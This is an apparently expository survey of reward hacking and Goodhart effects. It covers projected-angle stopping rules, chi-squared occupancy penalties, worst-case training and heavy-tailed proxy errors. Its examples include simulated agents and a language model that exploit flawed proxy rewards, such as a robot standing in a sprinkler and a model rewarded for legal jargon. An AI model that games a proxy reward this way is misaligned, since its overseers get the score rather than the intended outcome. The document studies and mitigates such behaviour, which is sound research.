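| Point on the path | Cleans the kitchen | Polishes the hall | V | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top edge | 100% | 67% | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| Top right corner | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 |

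As the policy moves toward the top edge, the robot cleans more, which both U and V reward, and polishes a little more. Once it always cleans the kitchen, it can raise V only by polishing more, so the policy moves along the edge and U falls. The best policy for U is in the top left corner, where U is 1.5.

The early rise is guaranteed whenever the angle is below 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the solid, away from every face. Moving a distance $d$ in V's direction changes the true return by

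$$d\,\lVert M R_U\rVert \cos\theta,$$

which is positive. At a face, the agent has to turn and follow the part of V's direction that runs along the face, and U may point the other way. For U to fall there, θ must be larger than the angle between V and the line that points straight out of the face. V leans 18 degrees from vertical in the robot's square. With θ below 18 degrees, U would have to rise along the top edge too.

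A larger angle makes it possible, but not certain, that U will fall. If polishing were worth 5 to the owner instead of −1, θ would be slightly larger, at 41 degrees, but U would rise all the way and the robot would end in the best corner.

A small change in V can also make the end point jump. If V valued polishing at −0.01, the robot would finish in the top left corner and get 1.5. At +0.01 it would finish in the top right corner and get 1, although the angle would change only from 18.2 to 18.6 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues show the same jump in a task with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. They train one agent on a proxy and another on the average of that proxy and the true reward. Only the first agent's true return rises and then falls, because its path bends towards a different corner when it meets the boundary.

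In a solid with many faces, the path turns many times, and each stretch raises V less steeply than the one before. If a later stretch were steeper, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the earlier one. The agent would have taken that line, which lies inside the solid because the solid has no dents. As optimisation goes on, the agent's path therefore turns further from the direction that raises V fastest, and the risk that U falls grows.

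### How often the fall happens

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment on small simulated tasks:

- Grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where the agent moves or waits and two opposite corners end the episode.
- Grids of up to 9 by 9 with a cliff along the bottom, where each move beside it risks a slip.
- Tasks with random transition probabilities and up to 512 states.
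- Branching trees up to nine levels deep.

For each task they drew two reward functions at random and set a fraction of the values to zero. One of the two served as the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures,

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1,$$

which run from the true reward $R_0$ to the unrelated reward $R_1$. The experimenters controlled optimisation pressure with a setting that makes the agent's choices more or less random. In one version the agent earns a bonus for randomness, which shrinks as the pressure rises. In the other it picks actions with probabilities that depend exponentially on their long-run value.

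Of the 30,400 resulting data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop, meaning that true return at full pressure was below its earlier peak. The paper's introduction describes the effect as occurring "with high probability", which is hard to reconcile with one case in five. Most of the drops were small. In follow-up runs on random tasks, the average drop, counting runs with no drop as zero, was roughly 1% to 3% of the range between the worst and best policies, based on the fitted lines.

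The follow-up runs support the geometric account, though not strongly. Drops were larger for proxies at a larger angle to the true reward (correlation 0.29), and the peak came later for closer proxies. Agents that discounted future rewards more had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no measurable difference. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06.

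The 19.3% depends on the mix of tasks and on how the experimenters made the proxies. Each proxy was the true reward blended with an unrelated one, so its errors were spread over the whole task. A proxy like the one in the running example, which is right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place, would be unusual in this sample.

Optimising a bad proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. The geometric picture would predict this if the angle were close to 90 degrees, because moving in V's direction would then barely change U. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines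 overoptimisation as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. By that definition the legal model was not overoptimised, even though training barely improved its true reward.

### When to stop

Designers who cannot see the true utility U cannot tell whether a turn has lowered it, but they can tell when it might have if they know that U lies within some angle θ of the proxy V. Let α be the angle between the agent's latest step and V's direction. Among the reward functions within θ of V, the one furthest from the step's direction is at an angle of α + θ to it. If α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the step lowers at least one reward function that could be U.

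The cosine of α is the step's gain in V per unit of distance, divided by the steepest possible gain. So the rule in Karwowski and colleagues is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_V(\pi_{i+1}) - J_V(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_V\rVert.$$

Everything here except θ can be computed without U. The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed. The robot's steps along the top edge gain V at 0.32 of the steepest rate, which is less than sin 37° (0.6), so the robot stops at the edge with a true return of 1.17.

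The rule never overshoots, because every step it allows raises or preserves the return of every candidate for U, including the real one. Once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too, because they are never steeper. The stopping point therefore gives the candidate that does worst there its highest return on the path. If the training method doesn't follow the steepest path, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the true return from falling.

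All of this requires θ to be a true upper limit on the angle between U and V, and to be below 90 degrees. If the designers wrongly believed that U was within 10 degrees of V, the threshold would be 0.17 and the robot would carry on to the corner. A limit that is too high is safe but makes the agent stop sooner. The paper suggests estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward, but neither gives a guaranteed limit without further assumptions.

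In the experiments, where the true reward was available, the rule prevented the Goodhart drop every time. It also gave up a lot of true reward compared with optimising fully:

| Task | Average true reward lost | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

These figures are for agents with the randomness bonus, and the other method's are similar. In some runs, stopping early lost the agent everything it would have gained, and in others it left the agent better off. Among runs that had a Goodhart drop, the fitted line shows stopping early breaking even when the drop is about 21% of the attainable range. Most drops were far smaller than that, so the rule usually lost more than it saved. It makes sense where a drop would be much worse than a missed gain, and its inventors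 recommend it for such cases.

The loss comes from guarding against every candidate at once. Just past the stopping point, only a few candidates for U begin to fall, and most would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues also give a bound on the regret. With both rewards scaled to length 1,

$$J_U(\pi^*) - J_U(\pi_n) \le \operatorname{diameter} - \lVert \mu_n - \mu_0\rVert \cos\theta.$$

The diameter of the solid limits how much true return could be gained, and the other term is the gain so far. But the proof assumes that every unit of distance gains cos θ, which is certain only before the first turn. After that, U may rise more slowly or fall, so the bound needs a further argument there.

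Another method in the same paper searches all policies, not just those on the path, for the one with the best worst-case return over the candidate reward functions. This amounts to maximising V with a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to V. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward, constructed from estimated occupancies.

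### What an angle of 58 degrees promises

In the running example, the projection subtracts the mean from U and from V. The angle between the resulting vectors is about 58 degrees, with a cosine of 0.53. True utility rises at first, as expected. Starting from the reference distribution, the agent lowers the probability of the 900 ordinary plans until they all reach zero at the same moment. Each good plan then has a probability of 0.99% and the exploit 1.98%, and expected true utility has risen from 0.09 to 0.78.

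From there the agent can raise V only by moving probability from the good plans to the exploit. It moves in a straight line, and true utility drops from 0.78 to −10. An angle well below 90 degrees therefore means that optimisation will help at first, but full optimisation can still give the worst possible result.

The stopping rule works well here. The second stretch makes an angle of 84 degrees with V, so any limit between 58 and 90 degrees stops the agent at 0.78. The designers therefore need only a rough idea of θ. The regret bound is much less useful because it is about 18.9 in the original units, while true utility varies by only 11 and the actual regret is 0.22.

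A limit on θ gives some information about the exploit. If the exploit were worth −100, V would be the same, but the angle would be 96 degrees and true utility would fall from the first step. If we know that θ is below 90 degrees, we can rule this case out.

The 0.78 is an average. An agent that stops there still takes the exploit about one time in 50, and then the result is −10. A commenter on the forum post announcing Karwowski and colleagues' paper made the more general point that stopping early tends to leave a policy quite random, so individual runs can go badly even when the expected return is protected. The commenter suggested treating the rule as one safety measure among several.

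### Does every state deserve equal weight?

Like the STARC distance, the angle shrinks if the list of plans grows while the exploit remains a single plan. If the designers split every ordinary and good plan into ten slight variants, the angle falls from 58 to 22 degrees, and with a thousand variants of each it falls to 2.3 degrees. Expected true utility at the stopping point rises to 0.98 with ten variants and 0.9998 with a thousand. A small angle therefore means that stopping early loses little true utility, but it doesn't make V safe to maximise.

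The projected angle gives every state and action the same weight, however rarely it occurs. Two rewards might look close only because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, while differing on the few that matter. One commenter on the post by Karwowski and colleagues called the equal weighting a very weird choice. Another, John Wentworth, objected that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". When British officials paid for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the reward then had nothing to do with what the officials wanted. Wentworth argued that a theory which assumes V stays close to U leaves out such cases.

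One of the paper's authors largely accepted the point. The author agreed that many proxies look close to U on the behaviour people have seen but are far from it by the projected angle, and that a uniform distribution is probably unlike anything an agent would meet in practice. The author defended equal weights because they follow naturally from the mathematics and test whether two rewards agree across most states, including ones that current behaviour rarely reaches. This is a reasonable answer to the snake farms, since a proxy that fails badly in many unvisited states will have a large angle. It doesn't help with a single exploit, which is as easy to miss with equal weights as it is when looking at ordinary behaviour.

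Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. In the video game Mario, an agent rewarded for moving right will at first also fall into pits more often than one that presses buttons at random. If a reward for falling into pits is among the candidates for U, the rule makes the agent stop before it learns to jump. A reply pointed out that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to V, which is right if the limit is tight. But the 44% average loss in the cliff tasks suggests the worry has some basis.

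The author concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that can estimate the distance as they go. Karwowski and colleagues outline one in their appendix. The agent optimises V until it meets the stopping rule. The designers then examine the true reward more closely, which gives them a better V and a smaller θ. If θ shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds, the agent provably ends at the best policy for U without true return ever falling. Nobody has shown that this works for language models, and another commenter noted that their training is probably very unlike steepest ascent through a solid of occupancy measures.

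## Correlation on ordinary behaviour, with a penalty for leaving it

Laidlaw and colleagues weight each state and action by how often a base policy σ reaches it, whereas the projected angle weights them all equally. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive roughly as they do now.

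### Correlated proxies and hackable ones

V is an *r-correlated proxy* if its reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over what the base policy does:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\sigma}\left[\frac{R_V - J_V(\sigma)}{s_V}\cdot\frac{R_U - J_U(\sigma)}{s_U}\right].$$

Here $s_U$ and $s_V$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under σ. Multiplying V by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves r unchanged. Changing V in states that the base policy never reaches also leaves r unchanged, so U and V can disagree there by any amount.

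In the running example, r is about 0.53. This equals the cosine of the 58-degree projected angle because the reference distribution happens to weight all plans equally. If the exploit were worth −100, r would be −0.10 and V would not count as a proxy.

In this framework, reward hacking means that a policy optimised for V has a lower true return than the base policy. V is *hackable* if fully maximising it has this result. V in the running example is hackable because its maximiser gets −10 and ordinary behaviour gets 0.089. This test is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which V fails if it reverses any pair of policies. If the exploit were worth 1.9, V would still reverse some pairs, but it would not be hackable in the newer sense, because its maximiser would get 1.9 and ordinary behaviour would get 0.1.

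The definition can also exclude a harmless proxy. For example, the shaped reward for the hallway robot has a correlation of −0.66 with the original reward if the base policy moves at random and both rooms are equally likely. A positive r is therefore not necessary for safe optimisation, and the running example shows that it isn't sufficient either.

### The guaranteed gain

Let z be the policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations:

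$$z = \frac{J_V(\pi) - J_V(\sigma)}{s_V}.$$

The main theorem in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper says that

$$\frac{J_U(\pi) - J_U(\sigma)}{s_U} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(z - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\sigma)}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward. Designers can measure z, on the right side, without knowing U. The square root is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. It grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures and vanishes when the correlation is perfect. If π ever does something that σ never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

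The proof takes one inequality. Subtract from each reward its mean under σ and divide by its standard deviation, and call the results u and v. The quantity v − ru is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Switching from σ to π changes its mean by

$$\sum_{s,a} \Bigl[\sqrt{\mu_\sigma}\,(v - ru)\Bigr]\left[\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_\sigma}{\sqrt{\mu_\sigma}}\right].$$

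The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at most the square root of the product of two sums of squares, which are the variance, 1 − r², and the chi-squared divergence. The mean of v − ru under π also equals z minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the theorem.

Here are two policies in the running example, with everything except the divergence in standard deviations:

| Behaviour | Chi-squared | Proxy gain z | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
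| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws from the top tenth of plans | 9 | 2.98 | 2.55 | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| Always takes the exploit | 999 | 6.23 | 26.9 | −39.3 | −23.1 |

For the top tenth, a gain of 0.82 standard deviations means an expected true utility of at least 0.45. The quantiliser's theorem guaranteed at least 0.89 for the same behaviour, so here the average overestimate gives a tighter bound than the correlation.

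The bound handles very rare exploits better than a distance between rewards does. In the version with a million plans, r rises to 0.9992, but the full maximiser's guaranteed gain is still about −34 standard deviations because its chi-squared divergence rises to 999,999.

To use the theorem for training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J_V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\sigma)}, \qquad \lambda = s_V\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

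In the running example, the best policy for this objective takes the exploit 2.2% of the time and a good plan otherwise, which gives an expected true utility of 0.76. The guarantee is zero for the base policy, so a policy that exactly maximises the guarantee can't do worse than the base policy, provided that r is correct.

The factor 1/r makes it look as though a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because z can never exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most

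$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\sigma)},$$

and the fraction in front rises with r, from 0.28 at r = 0.53 to 0.63 at r = 0.9.

The theorem also does not ensure that any improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one task where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee, and another where maximising the guarantee gives the best policy for U. Which of these a real task resembles is an empirical question.

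### Why KL divergence is not enough

A correlation controls little more than the variance of the proxy's error under the base policy. As the proof shows, that variance is enough to bound the loss using chi-squared divergence. KL divergence, however, can be small even when the loss is large.

Suppose one plan in a million has a true utility of −1,000, and V scores it at 0. That plan adds only 1 to the variance of the error, but an agent that takes it 1% of the time loses an average of 10 units of true utility. The agent's KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is 0.08, while its chi-squared divergence is about 100, whose square root, 10, equals the average loss. A KL penalty can still work well if large errors are rare enough, which a correlation alone does not establish.

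### Why closeness has to hold over the whole task

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the model according to how much its choice of action in each situation differs from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in longer tasks, no such penalty guarantees an improvement, whichever standard divergence the developers use and however they scale it.

Their counterexample has a good state that the agent can leave at any step for a bad state, where it stays forever. V ranks the bad state above the good one, but two other states, where U and V agree, keep the overall correlation positive. At γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step and a new policy leaves it with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in the good state is only 0.004, but the bad state's share of the discounted time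 spent in the good and bad states rises from a half to two thirds.

With r = 0.5, the new policy gains 0.083 on V and loses 0.083 on U. The action-by-action penalty, averaged over the task, is about 0.0003 before scaling. As γ approaches 1, this penalty shrinks towards zero while the loss stays about the same, so whatever scaling a designer chooses, there is a task where the penalty is too small to prevent the loss. The penalty on occupancy measures is 0.14 for this policy, more than its gain on V, so the agent would stay with the base policy.

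The same thing happened in a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The two KL divergences are equal for an ordinary chatbot, where the whole reply is a single action. They are still equal if each word fragment counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of fragments leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools, where the environment also affects what happens next.

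### Five experiments

To penalise occupancy, one needs to know how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a second neural network, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio, and the training procedure subtracts a corresponding amount from the proxy reward. They tested the method in five environments:

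- **Traffic:** A few autonomous cars join human drivers on a motorway. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. An unrestrained agent parks on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway never has to slow down for merging cars.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent doses insulin. The true reward is the patient's health and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
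- **Language model:** A small reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty did worse than the base policy. The table gives the median true return over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

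| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action by action | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, action by action | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | as above | 7.07 |
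| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | as above | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy made the biggest difference for glucose. Action-by-action penalties left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic it closed 84%. In the pandemic simulation KL did better than chi-squared but still closed only 21% of the gap, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The tomato robot did better with the penalised proxy than with the true reward, so the bottom row is not a real upper limit.

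For the language model, the two penalties had similar best scores, but chi-squared was much easier to tune. It beat the base policy at five of the tested strengths, which span a factor of 100. KL beat it at only two, which differ by a factor of about three. In the median run, an AI judge preferred the chi-squared model's replies to the base model's 52.8% of the time, and the five runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%. The KL model's median was 51.5%, but one run scored only 11.9%. The gains over the base model are small, and the "true" reward was itself a model, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on directly because they found that an agent could hack it too.

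These results make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength scored −54, almost as bad as no penalty. A strong penalty wasn't always safe either. The theory never calls for a λ above $s_V$, and at λ = $s_V$ a policy that solved the problem exactly could not do worse than the base policy. But in glucose, the version that penalises states and actions together scored −113 at that setting, well below the base policy's −72.6, probably because training only approximates the penalty and the best policy for it.

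### Training against the worst reward that fits

The theorem above is valid but loose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* finds the exact worst case. It considers every reward function that has correlation r with V under the base policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of these is worst for it. In the same units as before, the true gain is at least

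$$r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\sigma) - z^2}.$$

The geometry is much like that of the projected angle, except that the base policy now sets the weights. The change in behaviour is an arrow whose length is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Its component along V is z, and its component at right angles to V is the second square root. U lies at a fixed angle to V, with cosine r, but the part of U at right angles to V could point in any direction perpendicular to V. In the worst case, it points directly opposite to the arrow's perpendicular component.

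Laidlaw and colleagues' bound penalises the whole length of the arrow, including the part that V explains. Penalising only the sideways part, which V does not explain, raises the guarantee for an agent that picks from the top tenth of plans from 0.82 to 1.31. Of all the reward functions that fit the correlation, the worst for that agent would make each good plan worth 0.53 and the exploit worth 13, so the agent would take the exploit too seldom. For the full maximiser, the new guarantee is −23.1, which is exactly the utility it gets, because the actual U is the worst of those reward functions for an agent that always takes the exploit.

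The policy with the best guarantee is the one at which the stopping rule halted, and its expected true utility is 0.78. It shifts probability in exact proportion to V, so the arrow has no sideways part and every candidate for U improves by the same amount. The same policy has the best guarantee for any assumed r up to about 0.99, so the method doesn't need an accurate estimate of r in this example.

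It was far less forgiving in practice. The paper used versions of the same five environments with its own base policies, so its returns can't be compared directly with those in the previous table. The worst cases are measured in standard deviations of the true reward, and the base policy's worst case is zero.

| Environment | Base policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
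| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in every environment, and by a very large factor in traffic and the pandemic. On the true reward, it did better in two environments and worse in three. But every worst case in the table is negative, and an agent that repeated the base policy would score zero. So none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the base policy, and the training cannot have come close to finding the policy with the best worst case.

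Part of the problem is estimating how often the policies visit each state. In the traffic environment, the policy trained with the original chi-squared method spent 0.04% of its time on behaviour that the base policy never showed. That makes the true divergence infinite, so the guarantee no longer holds. Training the second network for longer halved this percentage, and worst-case training brought it to zero.

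Another variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This leaves fewer possible rewards, and the worst case became positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. But when the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The extra assumption therefore helps only if designers already know every feature that matters. Designers can still use the adversary's weights to find features that an agent might exploit. In the pandemic simulation, the policy trained with the ordinary penalty was most vulnerable on political cost, which the proxy had left out.

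### Letting the error grow with distance

Instead of a correlation, designers might assume that V's error is small near the base policy and can grow as the agent moves away. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this an error envelope. It is a function ε, which never decreases, such that

$$|J_V(\pi) - J_U(\pi)| \le \varepsilon\bigl(d(\pi,\sigma)\bigr)$$

for every policy, where d is the KL divergence from the base policy. If all the policies an agent can reach lie within distance D, V overrates none of them by more than ε(D).

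This follows immediately from the assumption, so everything depends on where the envelope comes from. One is always available if the error has a known range. Suppose V − U lies in an interval of width M. Then moving a distance d from the base policy changes the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

In the running example, the error runs from 0 to 12, so M is 12. The top tenth of plans has a KL divergence of 2.30 from ordinary behaviour, so the envelope allows the average error to change by up to 12.9, which is more than the whole range and therefore excludes nothing. The actual change is 0.108. Chi-squared divergence gives a limit of 1.14, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, because it uses the standard deviation of the error on ordinary plans, 0.38, instead of the full range. The envelope is useful only for very small moves away from ordinary behaviour or for small errors.

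A greater distance doesn't always mean a greater error, either. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely at first. All have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1. One system can shift probability towards the first output, to a KL divergence of 0.28. This reduces the overestimate, so the proxy never overrates the system by more than the initial 1/3. Another system can reach a divergence of only 0.013, but because it shifts probability towards the second output, its overestimate rises to 0.4.

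Another example shows which errors a distance penalty can handle. It has five outputs, a base policy that averages 0.31 on the true reward, and two faulty proxies:

- Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. As optimisation pressure increases, a flexible optimiser's true reward climbs to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.
- Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. True reward falls from the start. Even an optimiser restricted to a narrow family of policies, meant as a stand-in for editing a prompt, drops to 0.04.

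A penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour does little about proxy B, because B's fault is already present in ordinary behaviour. Checking each proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy would rule out B, at −0.43, and keep proxy A, at 0.93. The penalty would then limit the damage from A.

The distance also has to measure change in behaviour. Wahi points out that limiting the length or number of edits to a prompt is no substitute, because one added line can change nearly everything a language model does.

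### Estimating r without knowing U

All the guarantees based on correlation need a value for r, or at least a lower bound, but r depends on the hidden U. Laidlaw and colleagues partly solve this problem for learned rewards by showing that r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error of V on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. In the running example, the mean squared error is 0.144 and the variance is 0.191, so r must be at least 0.25, and its true value is 0.53.

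A rough estimate of r may be enough when r is low. As r rises from 0 to 0.5, the recommended penalty λ falls by only 13%. It falls by two thirds between 0.9 and 0.99, so the danger is in believing that a proxy is nearly perfect. Designers who know only that r is positive could set λ equal to $s_V$, but then the penalised objective never exceeds zero and the base policy is always among the best choices. To guarantee any improvement, they need a lower bound on r that is above zero.

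*Robust Optimization* tried nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of four environments and chose between them by comparing worst-case returns. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies had a better true return than the base policy, and in traffic only those trained at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did. The paper suggests starting with an r of about 0.3 or 0.4, but for glucose, training at 0.4 gave a return of −113.5, well below the base policy's −79.7. Worst-case returns are also the wrong evidence for choosing r, because they depend on V and on the assumed r and so can't show whether the real correlation is that high.

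A more direct method is to have people assign true rewards to a random sample of the base policy's behaviour, compute the correlation, and use the lower end of a confidence interval. This works if the errors are spread out. In the running example, though, a sample of 50 random plans would usually miss the exploit. U and V would then agree on every sampled plan, the estimated correlation would almost always be exactly 1, and the standard formula would give an interval of zero width. The recommended penalty would be zero, and the agent would take the exploit. The same would happen even if the exploit were worth −100 and the real correlation were negative.

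If designers label a random sample of plans, most will be plans that an optimiser would never choose. They could instead oversample high-scoring plans and reweight the results to estimate r on ordinary behaviour. In the running example, the highest-scoring plan would be the exploit.

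## Errors with heavy tails

The correlation r between U and V limits the variance of V's error on ordinary behaviour, but that variance can come from many moderate errors or a few enormous ones. An agent that selects hard for V usually does well if the errors are moderate, but may do no better than an agent that ignores V if they are rare and enormous.

### Equal variance, opposite results

Write V = U + X, where X is the error. Suppose that X is independent of U, so that knowing a plan's true utility gives no information about its error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. How good is a plan that scores m on V? U and X have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so given the sum they have the same expected value. The two expected values must add up to m, so

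$$E[U \mid V = m] = \frac{m}{2}.$$

When the true utility U and the error X have equal variance, half of any high score is true utility on average. In general, the share is Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(X)). With equal variances, the best of 1,000 random plans by V has an expected true utility of 2.3, and the best of a million has 3.4. More selection always increases the expected true utility, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

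Now keep U as it is and give X the density

$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},$$

which is a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It also has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score on V | Expected U, normal error | Expected U, Student t error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

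Both proxies have a correlation of 0.71 with U. The t error has the smaller average absolute size, at 0.64 against 0.80, and with it a high V is better evidence of a good plan for scores up to 3. Fewer than 2% of plans score above 3 on either proxy, so a tester who compared the two on ordinary plans would probably choose the proxy with the t error, which fails under strong selection.

The difference comes from how plans are most likely to reach an extreme score. When true utility and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely combines a true utility of 5 with an error of 5, because a combination becomes less probable as the sum of its squares grows, and 5² + 5² is half of 10² + 0². With the t error, an error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 plans, while a true utility above 5 occurs once in 3.5 million. Nearly all plans that score 10 therefore have an ordinary true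 utility and a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition of a heavy tail. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

An error distribution that is not heavy-tailed is *light-tailed*. Under the t distribution, errors above 10 are about eight times rarer than errors above 5. Under the normal distribution, the probability falls from one in 3.5 million for errors above 5 to about one in 10²³ for errors above 10.

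### Weak and strong Goodhart laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how U and V correlate among the plans an agent keeps when it selects an ever smaller top fraction by V. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, which makes extra optimisation useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, which makes extra optimisation harmful.

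An exponential error gives the weak law in its purest form. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X have an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. For any threshold m above 1, a plan with true utility u passes with probability

$$P(X > m-u) = e^{-\lambda m}\,e^{\lambda u}.$$

The threshold appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every plan. Raising the threshold further removes the same fraction of good and bad plans, so expected true utility stays constant, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1.

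The strong law holds when the error follows a power law, with a density that shrinks like $x^{-\beta}$. Such errors, when they exceed a threshold, do so by an average amount proportional to the threshold. For β = 4, errors above 3 average 4.5 and errors above 2 average 3. Suppose the agent keeps plans that score at least 3. Worthless plans need an error of at least 3 to pass, so those that pass score 4.5 on average. Plans worth 1 need an error of only 2, and those that pass score 4 on average. Among the plans that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher. As selection gets stricter, expected true utility rises, then falls, and finally returns to its average over all plans.

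It never drops below that average, because when the error is independent, a better plan is always more likely to pass a given threshold. In this setting, the strong law means that the agent loses its gains from selection but does no worse than ordinary behaviour.

The tail of U also matters. If U and X had the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a finite mean, the symmetry argument above would still give m/2. When both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among the top plans approaches 1 if U has the heavier tail and turns negative if the error does. In one of their examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of U's, and the harm appears only when the agent keeps about one plan in four million.

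For a bounded U and a power-law error, one suggested rule is to keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$ of plans. The minimum is about 48% at r = 0.9 and 14% at r = 0.99. To keep only the top 1% safely, designers would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and can be far too cautious. For the t error above, it would rule out any selection, although keeping the top 3% raises expected true utility from 0 to 1.4.

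### When the error depends on the true utility

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the running example, where the proxy is wrong only about the worst plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of dependence in which the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of U, but a thicker tail for worse plans. As the agent optimises V, expected true utility falls without limit.

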